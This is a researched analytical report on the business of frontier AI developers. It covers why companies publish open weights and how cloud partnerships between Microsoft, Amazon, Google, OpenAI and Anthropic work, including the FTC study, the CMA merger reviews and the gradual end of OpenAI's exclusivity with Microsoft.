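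Meta's choice not to publish fits poorly with the commercial explanation, because a company that is behind and does not sell access should have good reason to publish. The Next Web (2026) suggested that Meta wanted to keep its technical improvements to itself while it caught up. Meta was also moving toward selling access. By October it was offering outside developers its own API and a coding tool, Muse Code, so Zuckerberg's argument about revenue applied less well than it had in 2024.

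Meta then went back to releasing some of its models openly. On 10 August it published Muse Glimmer, a small model that can run on a personal computer (Chan, 2026, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*). Futurum Group thought this cost Meta almost no revenue, because several free models of that size already existed. Meta also said it would openly release Muse Spark 1.2, which Fortune (2026) described as Meta's most advanced model on the market. The same day, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg rejected the idea that AI is so dangerous that only a few should control it.

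Two months later, on 12 October, Meta launched a stronger model, Muse Wonder, and kept it closed. Three days after that it published Muse Spark Open, which it acknowledged was less capable. *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, as saying the company would generally not open its most powerful models "because of both safety and capabilities". "Capabilities" could mean that a stronger model is more dangerous or that it is more valuable, so the statement does not show which motive mattered more. Meta did give Muse Spark Open extra safety training and tested it against the company's own thresholds for severe risks.

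The licence for Muse Spark Open has what Meta calls "limited commercial terms", which let many developers use it free. Muse Glimmer, a smaller model, has a standard permissive licence, Apache 2.0, with no comparable limits. Meta therefore puts the fewest restrictions on the model that would have been hardest to sell, and it keeps its best model proprietary. One would expect this pattern from a company trying to limit lost revenue, but a company worried about misuse might grade its releases in much the same way.

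European law may also reward such a split. Constantin points out that the European Union's AI Act exempts free and open models from some documentation duties, unless they are powerful enough to pose systemic risk. But the exemption requires a genuinely free licence, so it fits Muse Glimmer better than Muse Spark Open.

### Other companies that publish weights

Competition helped push OpenAI to publish two gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025, its first language models with open weights since GPT-2. Altman had said that January, after DeepSeek's success, that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness. The larger gpt-oss model came close to o4-mini, one of OpenAI's paid models, on reasoning tests. But OpenAI was about to replace o4-mini with GPT-5, which it released two days later without publishing the weights. OpenAI had also postponed the gpt-oss release for more safety tests,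 in which its staff retrained the larger model for biological and computer attacks. They concluded that it remained below the company's threshold for high risk.

Mistral, a French developer founded in 2023, has no advertising or chip business to pay for its models. It became known for giving away small models, then began selling access to a stronger one, Mistral Large, in February 2024 without publishing the weights. In December 2025 it published the weights of a newer large model, Mistral Large 3, under a permissive licence. Mistral also earns money by installing and adapting models for companies and governments that want to run AI on their own machines. These customers may value open weights because they do not have to depend on Mistral indefinitely. This business can support a developer with a moderate research budget, but no developer has yet funded research on Anthropic's scale this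 way.

Nvidia fits the commercial account best. It publishes the weights of its Nemotron models along with much of the training data and the methods, and anyone who trains or runs a model based on Nemotron needs chips. Nvidia probably also benefits from having many independent model-builders as customers, because its largest buyers, such as Google and Amazon, design their own chips.

Alibaba sells cloud computing, and Xu and colleagues note that it charges customers to run the same Qwen models that it gives away. But Qwen3-Max, its largest model when it appeared in September 2025, was available only as a service. Meta and OpenAI also gave away capable models while charging for their best.

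DeepSeek is harder to explain because it publishes its leading models and has no large cloud business. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that secrecy gives only a temporary advantage when technology changes quickly, and that publishing earns respect and helps attract talent. Money from the hedge fund High-Flyer made it easier to act on that view. In any case, DeepSeek lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone who wanted its model. In February 2025 it temporarily stopped customers from adding credit to their API accounts because its servers were overloaded.

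Open weights also help Chinese developers reach foreign customers who would not send their data to a company in China. Several governments restricted DeepSeek's own application in early 2025, but an American or European host could still run the model on local computers. Alibaba's chairman appealed to similar concerns when he told an audience in Turin in October 2026 that open source was Europe's only route to independence. China's government also promotes open models, and private companies have reason to follow its wishes. The government's influence is hard to judge, because the commercial reasons would lead to many of the same releases.

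### Will open weights end the proprietary business?

In March 2026, Grogan argued in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that selling access to proprietary models was already failing as a business. According to the paper, open models had matched the performance of the leading models, inference was becoming nearly free, and most training data came from the public internet, so an expensive initial training run no longer kept competitors out. Grogan expected the profits to move to companies that build applications, and thought governments would prefer open weights because no supplier can withdraw them or change the terms of use.

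The rise of Chinese models supports this view. In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 came third in the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index of model ability, at about the level of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Grogan's own evidence is weaker. Grogan relies on DeepSeek's reported training cost, which covered only the final run, and on gains on standard tests that were smaller from GPT-3 to GPT-4 than from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Scores on those tests stop at 100%, so later models had less room to improve.

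Grogan has a stronger point about GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with less initial computing than GPT-4.5 by relying more on later rounds of training. This weakens the claim that each new leader needs a larger initial training run. But later training also takes computing and experiments, and a developer can keep the results private just as easily, so publishing old weights does not give competitors the next model.

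Customers have also kept paying for proprietary models. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic still charged customers several times what it cost to serve them, so free alternatives had evidently not forced its prices down to running cost. When its growth slowed in the third quarter, Mowshowitz pointed to a competing model, OpenAI's Astra, that was also proprietary. What Anthropic paid that quarter for computing at short notice suggests that inference was not becoming nearly free either.

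## Cloud partnerships and what each side receives

To earn money from their proprietary models, OpenAI and Anthropic needed chips to run them on and a way to reach business customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft had both, along with money to invest, and from 2019 onwards they supplied the two developers through agreements the companies call partnerships. The cloud provider contributes money and computing. In return, it receives a stake in the developer, a share of its revenue, access to its technology and the developer's promise to buy a large amount of cloud computing.

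### How a partnership differs from other deals

A cloud partnership combines a purchase of shares with a contract to supply computing, which can make one company the developer's shareholder, main supplier and competitor. A venture capital fund also buys shares in young companies, but it has no computing to sell them, so the companies can spend the money where they like. Under an ordinary supply contract, a company pays to rent servers and gives the supplier no shares.

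None of the three cloud providers bought a controlling stake in OpenAI or Anthropic, but a company can get much of what an acquisition offers without buying the business. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the chief executive and core team of Inflection, a chatbot developer, and gained access to its intellectual property. According to Linklaters' *The rise of ‘intelligent’ partnerships*, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) treated this as a merger, largely because the team had taken its know-how to Microsoft. The CMA cleared the deal because Inflection did little business in Britain. It also reviewed Microsoft's agreements with Mistral and found them not significant enough to make Mistral dependent on Microsoft.

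### What the American study covered

Much of what outsiders know about the terms comes from *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In January 2024 the FTC sent compulsory orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet. It used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand answers and documents from companies even when it does not suspect them of breaking the law. It asked for the contracts, the strategic reasons for each deal, senior managers' analyses of its effect on competition, and documents about exclusivity and privileged access. The companies supplied evidence up to September 2024, and FTC staff added public information up to January 2025.

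| Partnership | Reported investment | Reported commitment to buy cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, not counting any commitment tied to Amazon's latest $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

These amounts came from press reports and company announcements, not from the confidential documents. The FTC had to protect trade secrets, so it blacked out many names and numbers and often wrote only that "at least one" partnership contained a given term, without naming it. The CMA reviewed the same three partnerships as possible mergers over much the same period, and its decisions provide some of the missing details.

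### Shares, revenue and a say in decisions

When the FTC published its findings, Microsoft had a right to part of OpenAI's profits, reportedly capped at $92 billion. Amazon and Google took non-voting stakes in Anthropic. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) explains that Amazon invested its first $4 billion through two convertible notes, one for $1.25 billion in September 2023 and one for $2.75 billion in March 2024. Such notes later produced most of Anthropic's reported loss of $80.7 billion.

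A share of a developer's revenue brings in money even while the developer is making losses, whereas a stake pays off only if the developer becomes more valuable. According to press reports, all three cloud providers had a revenue share, which included a share of what customers paid the developer directly through its own API. The FTC found revenue sharing in the documents of more than one partnership. Microsoft and OpenAI each made payments to the other.

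Investors without votes can still have some influence. Amazon and Google each obtained the right to consult with and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues. Google's right was in a side letter first signed in October 2022. The CMA learned of that letter only in April 2024, while examining Amazon's deal, according to its *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024).

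Microsoft had a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI's non-profit from December 2023 until July 2024. It gave up the seat while competition regulators were examining the partnership. OpenAI said it would keep holding regular meetings with its main partners and investors, so Microsoft still had a source of information.

### Exclusivity and equal treatment

From 2019 OpenAI had to use Microsoft's cloud, Azure, for its research, products and API. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) describes this exclusivity, which the two companies began to loosen in January 2025. Anthropic never accepted an equivalent term, and its agreements with Amazon and Google left it free to buy computing from other providers and sell its models elsewhere.

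A parity clause is less strict than exclusivity. It requires the developer to treat its backer's platform at least as well as another channel that sells the same models. In at least one of the partnerships, the models on the provider's cloud had to match those on the developer's own API. Under that clause, the developer could not attract direct customers by releasing a new model early on its own API or by keeping the best version there.

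One provider's internal notes listed other kinds of parity it had sought, including equal features, support, prices and marketing. It also wanted the developer's salespeople to earn as much on one kind of sale as on another, but the FTC redacted the descriptions of both kinds. The provider may not have received everything it sought.

FTC staff found that developers sought cloud partnerships partly to reach the providers' customers. A business that already buys its computing from Amazon can add Claude to the same account without approving a new supplier, as the food-delivery company DoorDash did to build a voice assistant. By 2026, nearly half of Anthropic's revenue came through the three providers' marketplaces.

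### How circular spending works

All three partnerships required the developer to spend heavily on its backer's cloud. When Amazon agreed in September 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, Anthropic reportedly committed to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years. This kind of arrangement, in which an investor's money returns to it as purchases of its own products, is called circular spending. Chip makers have since made similar investments in their customers.

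Suppose a cloud provider invests $4 billion in a developer, which then spends $3 billion of it on the provider's cloud. Suppose also that the provider spends $1.8 billion to supply that computing.

| Step | Effect on the provider's cash |
|---|---|
| Provider buys its stake | −$4.0 billion |
| Developer pays for cloud computing | +$3.0 billion |
| Provider pays for chips, electricity and staff | −$1.8 billion |
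| Net result | −$2.8 billion |

The provider has paid a net $2.8 billion in cash for a $4 billion stake. If the stake becomes worthless, the provider loses $2.8 billion instead of $4 billion. Its cloud business also reports $3 billion of sales and $1.2 billion of profit, funded by the provider's own investment. The developer gets the computing and has $1 billion left for other expenses, such as salaries.

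The saving disappears if the provider could have sold the same computing to another customer at the same price. It would then have made the $1.2 billion profit without investing anything. The deal instead leaves it $2.8 billion out of pocket, so the stake costs it the full $4 billion. Microsoft and Amazon both told investors in 2024 that they had less AI capacity than customers wanted. During such a shortage, the cash figures overstate the benefit of circular spending to the provider. The benefit is greater when the provider builds extra capacity because the developer has promised to use it.

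FTC staff found signs in internal documents that several of the companies regarded investments and cloud commitments as linked, and one provider listed a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. These documents cast doubt on one provider's public statement that it negotiated the two separately, using different teams. A provider also noted that its potential losses were limited because it could resell the equipment or use it internally if its partner ran out of money.

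Anthropic had reportedly committed to spend at least $3 billion with Google, more than the $2.55 billion Google had invested in it. Some of that spending therefore had to come from other investors or from Anthropic's customers.

### Computing, technology and information

Cloud providers routinely give discounts to customers that commit to spending a certain amount. Google, for example, advertised about 56% off some chip rentals for a three-year commitment. FTC staff found that some AI partners received much larger discounts than some of those advertised. This does not prove that the partners got special treatment, because other large customers also negotiate private discounts, which the FTC did not ask about.

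Besides providing cheap computing, Microsoft built a supercomputer exclusively for OpenAI. When it announced the machine in 2020, Microsoft ranked it among the five most powerful publicly known in the world. Under their 2023 contract, Microsoft had to build more supercomputers and OpenAI had to buy them. Cloud providers also lent their partners engineers, who could help when a server failed or a model did not run properly on the provider's equipment.

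In return, Microsoft received an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property. OpenAI could still use its own technology, and the licence excluded some of it, including anything related to artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that could match people across most kinds of work. Microsoft's Satya Nadella said in November 2023 that the company could carry on if OpenAI disappeared, since "we have the compute, we have the data, we have everything". Amazon received a narrower licence, which let it build Anthropic's models into its own services but allowed Anthropic to license them to others too.

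At least one partnership let employees of each company work inside the other, and one of the five companies called these employees "the primary vehicle" for transferring technical knowledge. At least one provider planned to train its models on text produced by its partner's models. The providers' search engines, office software and other products also collect data useful for training, and at least one developer sought or planned to seek access to it.

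At least one contract required the developer to share financial and performance information. One provider saw weekly revenue trends, and at least one had its partner's customer numbers. Such data helps a provider decide where to build data centres and what to put in them. An internal document quoted by the FTC described one partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure". But the provider can also see from the same data how well a competitor's products are selling.

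The partners also designed chips together. Anthropic worked with Amazon on later generations of its Trainium chips, and OpenAI tested its models on Microsoft's Maia chip and helped refine the design. A developer that trains large models can find weaknesses the chip's designers would otherwise miss, and it may get cheaper computing as a result. The collaboration also makes it harder for the developer to switch cloud providers. Amazon, for example, rents out Trainium chips only through its own cloud, and software written for them must be changed to run on Nvidia's chips.

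### What the backers wanted

Cloud providers had an important motive in selling computing, both to the AI developer and to other customers. One provider wrote that its association with a well-known AI developer had attracted other companies to its cloud for training large models. Providers also wanted to offer the most capable models on their platforms because customers might otherwise go elsewhere for them.

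The cloud providers also wanted models for their own products. Microsoft put OpenAI's models into Bing and its office software, and Amazon reportedly turned to Claude to improve its Alexa voice assistant. Executives at one provider agreed that it made no sense to invest in a developer while also funding a full model development effort of their own. At least one provider saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive.

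The backer's attitude matters a great deal to the developer. A backer that has given up on building its own leading model will remain a customer, but if it sees the partnership as temporary, the developer is helping to train a competitor. The FTC redacted the names, but all three providers were already offering their own models on their platforms by the end of 2024, and Microsoft has since released more.

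A third motive was to guard against falling behind. One provider feared that if it waited for its own models to mature, it would risk "not participating in developing the necessary IP" (intellectual property) to build and run AI applications. Another wanted to keep a major developer from training its models only on a competitor's chips. Google already had strong models when it invested in Anthropic, so it did not need Claude the way Amazon did. It probably valued Anthropic as a large customer for its cloud and chips, and as an investment that would gain value if Claude did better than Gemini.

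These documents are better evidence of motive than press releases because they were written for colleagues, but a manager who wants a deal approved still has reason to play up its benefits.

### How the partnerships might harm competition

A cloud provider that owns part of one developer might give other developers less computing power, or charge them more. FTC staff found that supply was tight. In 2023 one provider wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods but could not sign long contracts. A provider also complained that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of its chips, which encouraged hoarding.

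Neither document shows that the partnerships caused the shortage. A provider has reason to favour a customer that buys billions of dollars of computing, whether or not it owns shares in that customer. Showing harm from the investment itself would require finding a provider that turned away a developer it would have served without the investment. The partnerships could also hurt smaller cloud companies if the largest buyers of AI computing have committed most of their spending elsewhere.

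Switching costs are a more direct effect, because they follow from the contracts and the technology. Exclusivity and spending commitments limit where a developer can buy. Even without them, moving to a different cloud takes work, and switching to different chips means rewriting the software that controls them. Some providers also charge customers for taking large amounts of data out. The FTC pointed out that OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move to Azure and still seemed to be moving 17 months later. The evidence for this is thin, because it consists of a December 2020 change to OpenAI's public code, labelled "move to azure", and a company may update old public code long after it has moved the systems that matter.

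The concern about sensitive information also applies to developers outside the partnerships. All three providers run marketplaces where their own models compete with other companies' models, and at least one made business decisions using data on how often customers chose its own models and how often they chose others. A provider could see which types of model customers liked and build similar ones. One of the five companies wrote of the risk that providers would end up "cloning" their partners' research, though FTC staff did not report a proven case.

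### Disagreement among the commissioners

The FTC's five commissioners voted unanimously in January 2025 to let staff publish the findings, but they disagreed about their significance. Lina Khan, then the agency's chair, said the study showed how such partnerships could lock developers in, deprive start-ups of what they need and reveal sensitive information.

In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) supported publishing the terms but objected to the pages on possible harm to competition. Ferguson argued that a quick study of three deals between five companies could not support broad conclusions about the industry. The objection was fair, since FTC staff had written that measuring the effect on competition was beyond the scope of the study. But the objection does not weaken the findings on what the contracts required, which came from the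 companies' own documents.

Ferguson's statement also warned that the FTC must stop large technology firms from blunting a competitive threat by controlling AI developers. Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, shared Ferguson's objection to the pages on competition and also asked whether contracts between cloud companies and AI developers might restrict what the public can say or read.

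Ferguson became FTC chair that month. Squire Patton Boggs' *FTC Report on AI Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement* argues that the study's stated limits make it a weak basis for any future case, but gives similar weight to the new leadership's criticism of large technology firms.

### The British merger decisions

The CMA can review a deal as a merger only if one company gains some degree of control over another and the deal is large enough. The lowest degree of control is "material influence", the ability to affect the other company's commercial policy, and the next degree is the ability to decide that policy. At the time of the Anthropic reviews, a deal was large enough if the target had more than £70 million of UK sales or the two companies together supplied at least 25% of some product or service in the UK.

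| Partnership | Decision | Why the CMA did not take it further |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | 27 September 2024 | Too small in the UK; the CMA did not decide whether Amazon had influence |
| Google and Anthropic | 19 November 2024 | Google had not gained material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | 5 March 2025 | Microsoft had strong influence but did not control OpenAI |

Anthropic's UK sales were below the review threshold, so the Amazon decision is little evidence that the partnership was harmless. Anthropic has since grown so much that its size would probably no longer keep a similar deal out of review.

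In the Google case, the CMA examined whether Google had influence over Anthropic. Anthropic bought computing from both Google and Amazon, sold its models through several channels and raised money from many investors, some of whom had the same or similar consultation rights. The CMA read many internal documents and found that most contact between the companies was about technical matters. It found no sign that Anthropic deferred to Google's interests in its commercial decisions. Having several backers evidently gave Anthropic some protection from the influence of any one of them.

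OpenAI had much less protection. The CMA opened its investigation in December 2023, shortly after OpenAI's board had dismissed Sam Altman and reinstated him within days. Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and any OpenAI employee who wanted to leave, which made it look as though Microsoft might be in charge. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had influenced events but not driven them. Microsoft had received less than an hour's notice of the dismissal, and OpenAI's own staff had organised the petition in which most of them threatened to resign.

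Microsoft's control of OpenAI's computing was a more lasting source of power. OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had no material influence over it, but in September 2024 it said Microsoft had a hold over five critical inputs. By then OpenAI was seeking looser computing terms, so it had reason to emphasise Microsoft's power, but the documents supported much of what it said. Some action by Microsoft, redacted by the CMA, had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with some companies that used other clouds.

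In early 2023, OpenAI asked Microsoft about working with a software company that competed with one of Microsoft's products. The collaboration did not go ahead, although the other company later built a product using OpenAI's API. But Microsoft's power had limits. OpenAI made a deal with Apple, found new investors and launched a business version of ChatGPT aimed at Microsoft's customers. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had a high degree of influence but could not decide OpenAI's commercial policy, particularly after the January 2025 changes made OpenAI less dependent on it for computing.

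British merger law requires a change in control, so timing mattered. The CMA thought Microsoft had gained material influence in 2019, but it had not investigated then because AI was at an early stage and OpenAI sold nothing in Britain. When Microsoft told it about the $10 billion investment of 2023, the CMA decided that the level of influence had probably not changed. By 2025 it was too late to review what had happened in 2019. Microsoft could therefore gain a great deal of influence over a leading developer without a full merger review. According to the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023), the formal inquiry began on 4 March 2025 and ended the next day, after about fifteen months of preliminary work.

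The CMA stressed that its decision did not clear Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI of competition concerns. The European Commission concluded in 2024 that Microsoft's investment had not given it lasting control of OpenAI.

Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft's $13 Billion OpenAI Tie-Up Cleared by UK Watchdog* (2025) noted that Microsoft still faced a separate CMA investigation of its cloud services. In January 2025, that investigation had provisionally found that Microsoft, Amazon and Google held strong positions in supplying AI computing, and that partnerships with developers might be important to how they competed. In July 2025, the investigating panel recommended that the CMA consider special conduct rules for Amazon and Microsoft. Such rules could apply to a company's behavior in the cloud market even if it has not taken control of another company.

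## Why exclusive cloud deals gave way to many suppliers

In 2019 OpenAI accepted $1 billion from Microsoft and agreed to use Microsoft as its only cloud provider. By late 2026 OpenAI was also renting computing capacity from Microsoft's competitors and had agreed to sell its models through Amazon and Google. Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights in stages and received something in return each time. Anthropic never granted exclusive rights and had several suppliers and sales channels much earlier than OpenAI did.

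### What exclusivity is worth to each side

An exclusive cloud deal can cover the computing a developer buys, the models it sells, or both. If a developer must rent all its computing from one cloud provider, the provider can build data centres knowing who will use them. If only that provider's cloud can offer the developer's models, businesses that want the models must become the provider's customers. In exchange, the provider may supply money and chips that a young developer could not get on ordinary terms. Exclusivity is a small disadvantage while the developer has few customers and no better offers, but a larger one once the provider cannot deliver enough computing or large customers want the models on a different cloud.

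The mathematician John Nash worked out in 1950 how two sides might divide the value of a deal. Each side gets at least what it would have without the deal, which economists call its best alternative. They share whatever the deal adds beyond those alternatives, equally in the simplest case. If the deal is worth *V* in total, and the alternatives are worth *d* to the developer and *p* to the provider, then an equal split gives the developer *d* + (*V* − *d* − *p*) ÷ 2.

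Suppose a partnership between a cloud provider and an AI developer is worth $10 billion a year. Without it, the provider would make $4 billion and the developer $1 billion, so the partnership adds $5 billion. If they split that gain equally, the developer gets $3.5 billion and the provider $6.5 billion. If another cloud company then offers the developer terms worth $5 billion, the partnership adds only $1 billion, and an equal split gives the developer $5.5 billion and the provider $4.5 billion. The developer gets more because its alternative has improved, even though the partnership is still worth $10 billion.

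OpenAI could not leave like the developer in this example, because its contract ran to 2030. Without a new agreement, the old one would stay in force, so Microsoft had no reason to give up exclusivity for nothing. But if exclusivity was worth $2 billion a year to Microsoft and cost OpenAI $3 billion a year in lost business, OpenAI could pay Microsoft any yearly amount in between to end it, and both would be better off. Exclusivity is therefore likely to end when it costs the developer more than it is worth to the provider, and the provider is likely to receive some compensation.

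### The contract from 2019 to 2025

| Version | Where OpenAI could get computing | Where it could sell |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Microsoft's Azure cloud only | Microsoft was its "preferred partner" for commercial use |
| January 2023 | Azure only | Its own API, running on Azure, and Microsoft's Azure service |
| January 2025 | Elsewhere, if Microsoft turned down the business | API still on Azure only |
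| October 2025 | Anywhere | API on Azure only, with few exceptions; other products on any cloud |
| April 2026 | Anywhere, with Microsoft as the main partner | Any cloud, but new products normally reach Azure first |

OpenAI needed money more than it needed a cloud supplier when it agreed to use only Microsoft's cloud in 2019. It had already used other clouds, including Google's, as GeekWire reported at the time. OpenAI (2019) explained that its research needed a lot of capital for computing power, and that building a product to pay for it would have changed the laboratory's focus. It planned to license some of its technology through Microsoft instead. Microsoft gained a demanding customer for which to develop new supercomputers (Microsoft, 2019). OpenAI gave up little by accepting one cloud because it had almost nothing to sell.

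Microsoft and OpenAI renewed the arrangement in January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT's release. Microsoft promised a further investment, and OpenAI (2023) said Azure would remain the exclusive provider for "all OpenAI workloads across our research, API and products". OpenAI now had a very popular product but needed money and chips even more urgently than before, so it accepted a broad restriction shortly before demand for its models made that restriction a disadvantage.

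Microsoft loosened its hold on OpenAI's computing first. In January 2025 it exchanged exclusivity over new capacity for a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer it the business before going to another provider. Microsoft also approved OpenAI's plans to build its own capacity, mainly for research and training (Microsoft, 2025). In return, OpenAI made a large new commitment to buy from Microsoft's cloud, Azure, and its API stayed exclusive to Azure. The changes were announced on the same day as Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture with SoftBank, Oracle and others.

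Microsoft had good reason to give up control of supply before control of sales. It was short of AI capacity, so it could not have served all of OpenAI's growth. Exclusive sales still brought customers to Azure. A right of first refusal also gave Microsoft some protection, because a competing cloud company might negotiate a contract and then lose it to Microsoft. Google still agreed in the summer of 2025 to run some of OpenAI's services, according to *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026).

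In October 2025 Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. OpenAI also wanted Microsoft's support for its conversion into a public benefit corporation, so the $250 billion was not simply the price of ending that right. Part of SoftBank's investment depended on completing the conversion by the end of the year, so OpenAI had much to lose by refusing a deal, which strengthened Microsoft's position. OpenAI (2025) valued Microsoft's 27% stake in the new company at roughly $135 billion.

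Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue and its exclusive rights were to end once OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), so OpenAI had a financial reason to announce it early. The October contract required an independent panel of experts to verify any such announcement. It also extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products to 2032, including models developed after AGI.

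Each company also gained some freedom to work with the other's competitors. Microsoft could pursue AGI alone or with other partners, but until AGI arrived, it had to stay under a set computing limit when using OpenAI's technology for this purpose. OpenAI could develop products with other companies and offer the non-API ones on any cloud. It could also sell API access to American national security customers on any cloud.

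Less than a week later, OpenAI agreed to spend at least $38 billion with Amazon over seven years, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Amazon strike 7-year, $38 billion deal* (2025). The contract gave OpenAI more computing power but did not let Amazon sell OpenAI's main models to its own customers.

### How Amazon became a second major partner

On 27 February 2026, Amazon promised to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI expanded its $38 billion contract with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, by $100 billion over eight years. OpenAI also committed to use about two gigawatts of computing capacity from Amazon's Trainium chips (OpenAI, 2026).

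Amazon firmly committed only $15 billion of its investment in OpenAI at the outset. GeekWire examined Amazon's regulatory filings and found that Amazon could buy the remaining $35 billion of shares whenever it chose, but would have to buy them if OpenAI listed on the stock market or if a milestone that Amazon redacted was reached. The obligation expires at the end of 2028, so a listing in 2027, the earliest OpenAI now plans, would still trigger it. The commitment also ends if the two companies terminate a separate, unpublished collaboration agreement, so Amazon's investment depends partly on OpenAI remaining its commercial partner.

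The filings also mention a confidentiality agreement between Amazon and OpenAI dated May 2023, four months before Amazon announced its first investment in Anthropic. Amazon was evidently in contact with both developers that year, though the agreement doesn't show how serious its talks with OpenAI were.

Microsoft still had exclusive rights to OpenAI's API in February, so Amazon and OpenAI designed their joint product around those rights. A "stateless" API treats each request separately. Amazon and OpenAI planned a "stateful" service that would remember earlier work and let an agent continue a long task across several programs. Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that Azure remained the only cloud for stateless access. Amazon also became the only outside cloud company allowed to sell Frontier, OpenAI's system for managing teams of agents, although Frontier continued to run on Microsoft's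 computers.

The boundary was open to dispute because a service that remembers earlier requests still lets a customer's software use OpenAI's models. Windows Central mentioned a report that Microsoft was considering legal action over the deal. The joint statement was friendlier and said the two companies' agreements had always allowed for such collaborations.

In April, OpenAI's new revenue chief, Denise Dresser, told staff in a memo that the Microsoft partnership had been "foundational to our success" but had "limited our ability to meet enterprises where they are". For many businesses, she wrote, that meant Bedrock, Amazon's platform for AI models. She called customer interest in the Amazon arrangement "frankly staggering", according to Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft*.

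The memo is good evidence of what OpenAI wanted but weak evidence of how many sales it had lost, because a sales chief writing to staff has reason to sound enthusiastic about a new channel, and inquiries do not always lead to purchases. Fried (2026) noted in *OpenAI brings its frontier models to rival Google Cloud* that neither OpenAI nor Amazon had published a figure for the extra business by October 2026. Selling through Amazon still makes commercial sense, because many businesses already keep their data and software on its cloud.

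### What each side gained in April 2026

On 27 April 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI removed the remaining exclusivity. OpenAI (2026) listed the main terms:

- OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider. New products reach Azure first, unless Microsoft cannot support them and chooses not to.
- Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but OpenAI can now license them to others too.
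- Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue.
- OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft the same percentage of its own revenue until 2030, up to a total limit that the companies did not disclose. Technical progress no longer affects these payments.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) described a trade in which Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models and could keep all the money from reselling them on Azure. Bargaining theory predicts this kind of payment, and Azure purchases had accompanied both previous concessions. The pattern doesn't show how well either side did, because nobody outside the two companies knows what exclusivity was worth to them.

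The change to OpenAI's payments helped both companies plan. Microsoft no longer risked losing this income if a panel decided that AGI had arrived. OpenAI gained a cap on what it would owe, which should matter to prospective investors. In February, the revenue share also covered OpenAI's income from other clouds. If the April contract left that unchanged, Microsoft earns something whenever Amazon sells an OpenAI model. Either way, Microsoft gains from OpenAI's wider sales as a large shareholder, so exclusivity had become less valuable to it than it would be to a cloud provider with no stake.

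Microsoft also had other models to offer by then. Its Copilot assistants were using models from OpenAI or Anthropic in October 2025, according to a comment quoted in *Microsoft to Get 27% of OpenAI, Access to AI Models Until 2032*. The next month, Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which committed to buy $30 billion of Azure computing. Microsoft now sells Claude to its cloud customers alongside OpenAI's models. In June 2026, it presented more of its own models. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) links them to Microsoft's new freedom to compete with OpenAI.

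Analysts interviewed by Foley suggested two further motives. Wes Miller thought the looser terms would help with regulators worried about Microsoft locking in its partner and customers. David Berry pointed to a general shift towards using several models, which lets Microsoft offer whichever is best but forces OpenAI to keep competing with other developers. Ending the dispute over Amazon's service probably mattered too, because a lawsuit between OpenAI and one of its largest shareholders could have damaged both.

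OpenAI's models reached Amazon's platform soon afterwards, and in October OpenAI announced an agreement with Google Cloud. Google's customers will be able to pay for the models with money they have already committed to spend with Google. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Frontier Models Join Google Cloud’s Model Garden in Limited Preview* (2026) reported that at first only invited businesses could use the three models, and only for development and internal testing. Google and OpenAI planned to open access to all customers within weeks.

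### How Anthropic avoided a single partner

Anthropic's timing probably helped it avoid exclusive terms. Microsoft's exclusive contract with OpenAI may have made this easier, because it prevented Amazon from offering OpenAI's models to its customers and left Amazon with few comparable alternatives. Google was also interested in Anthropic, so Anthropic had a better fallback when negotiating with either company than OpenAI seems to have had in 2019.

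Amazon and Google made Anthropic much larger offers in April 2026. On 20 April, Amazon promised $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion more if Anthropic reached certain milestones, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Four days later, Google offered $10 billion in cash and up to $30 billion more if Anthropic met performance targets. Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed both parts of Google's offer, so the often-quoted total of $40 billion is a maximum. Google also agreed to support a large expansion of Anthropic's computing capacity.

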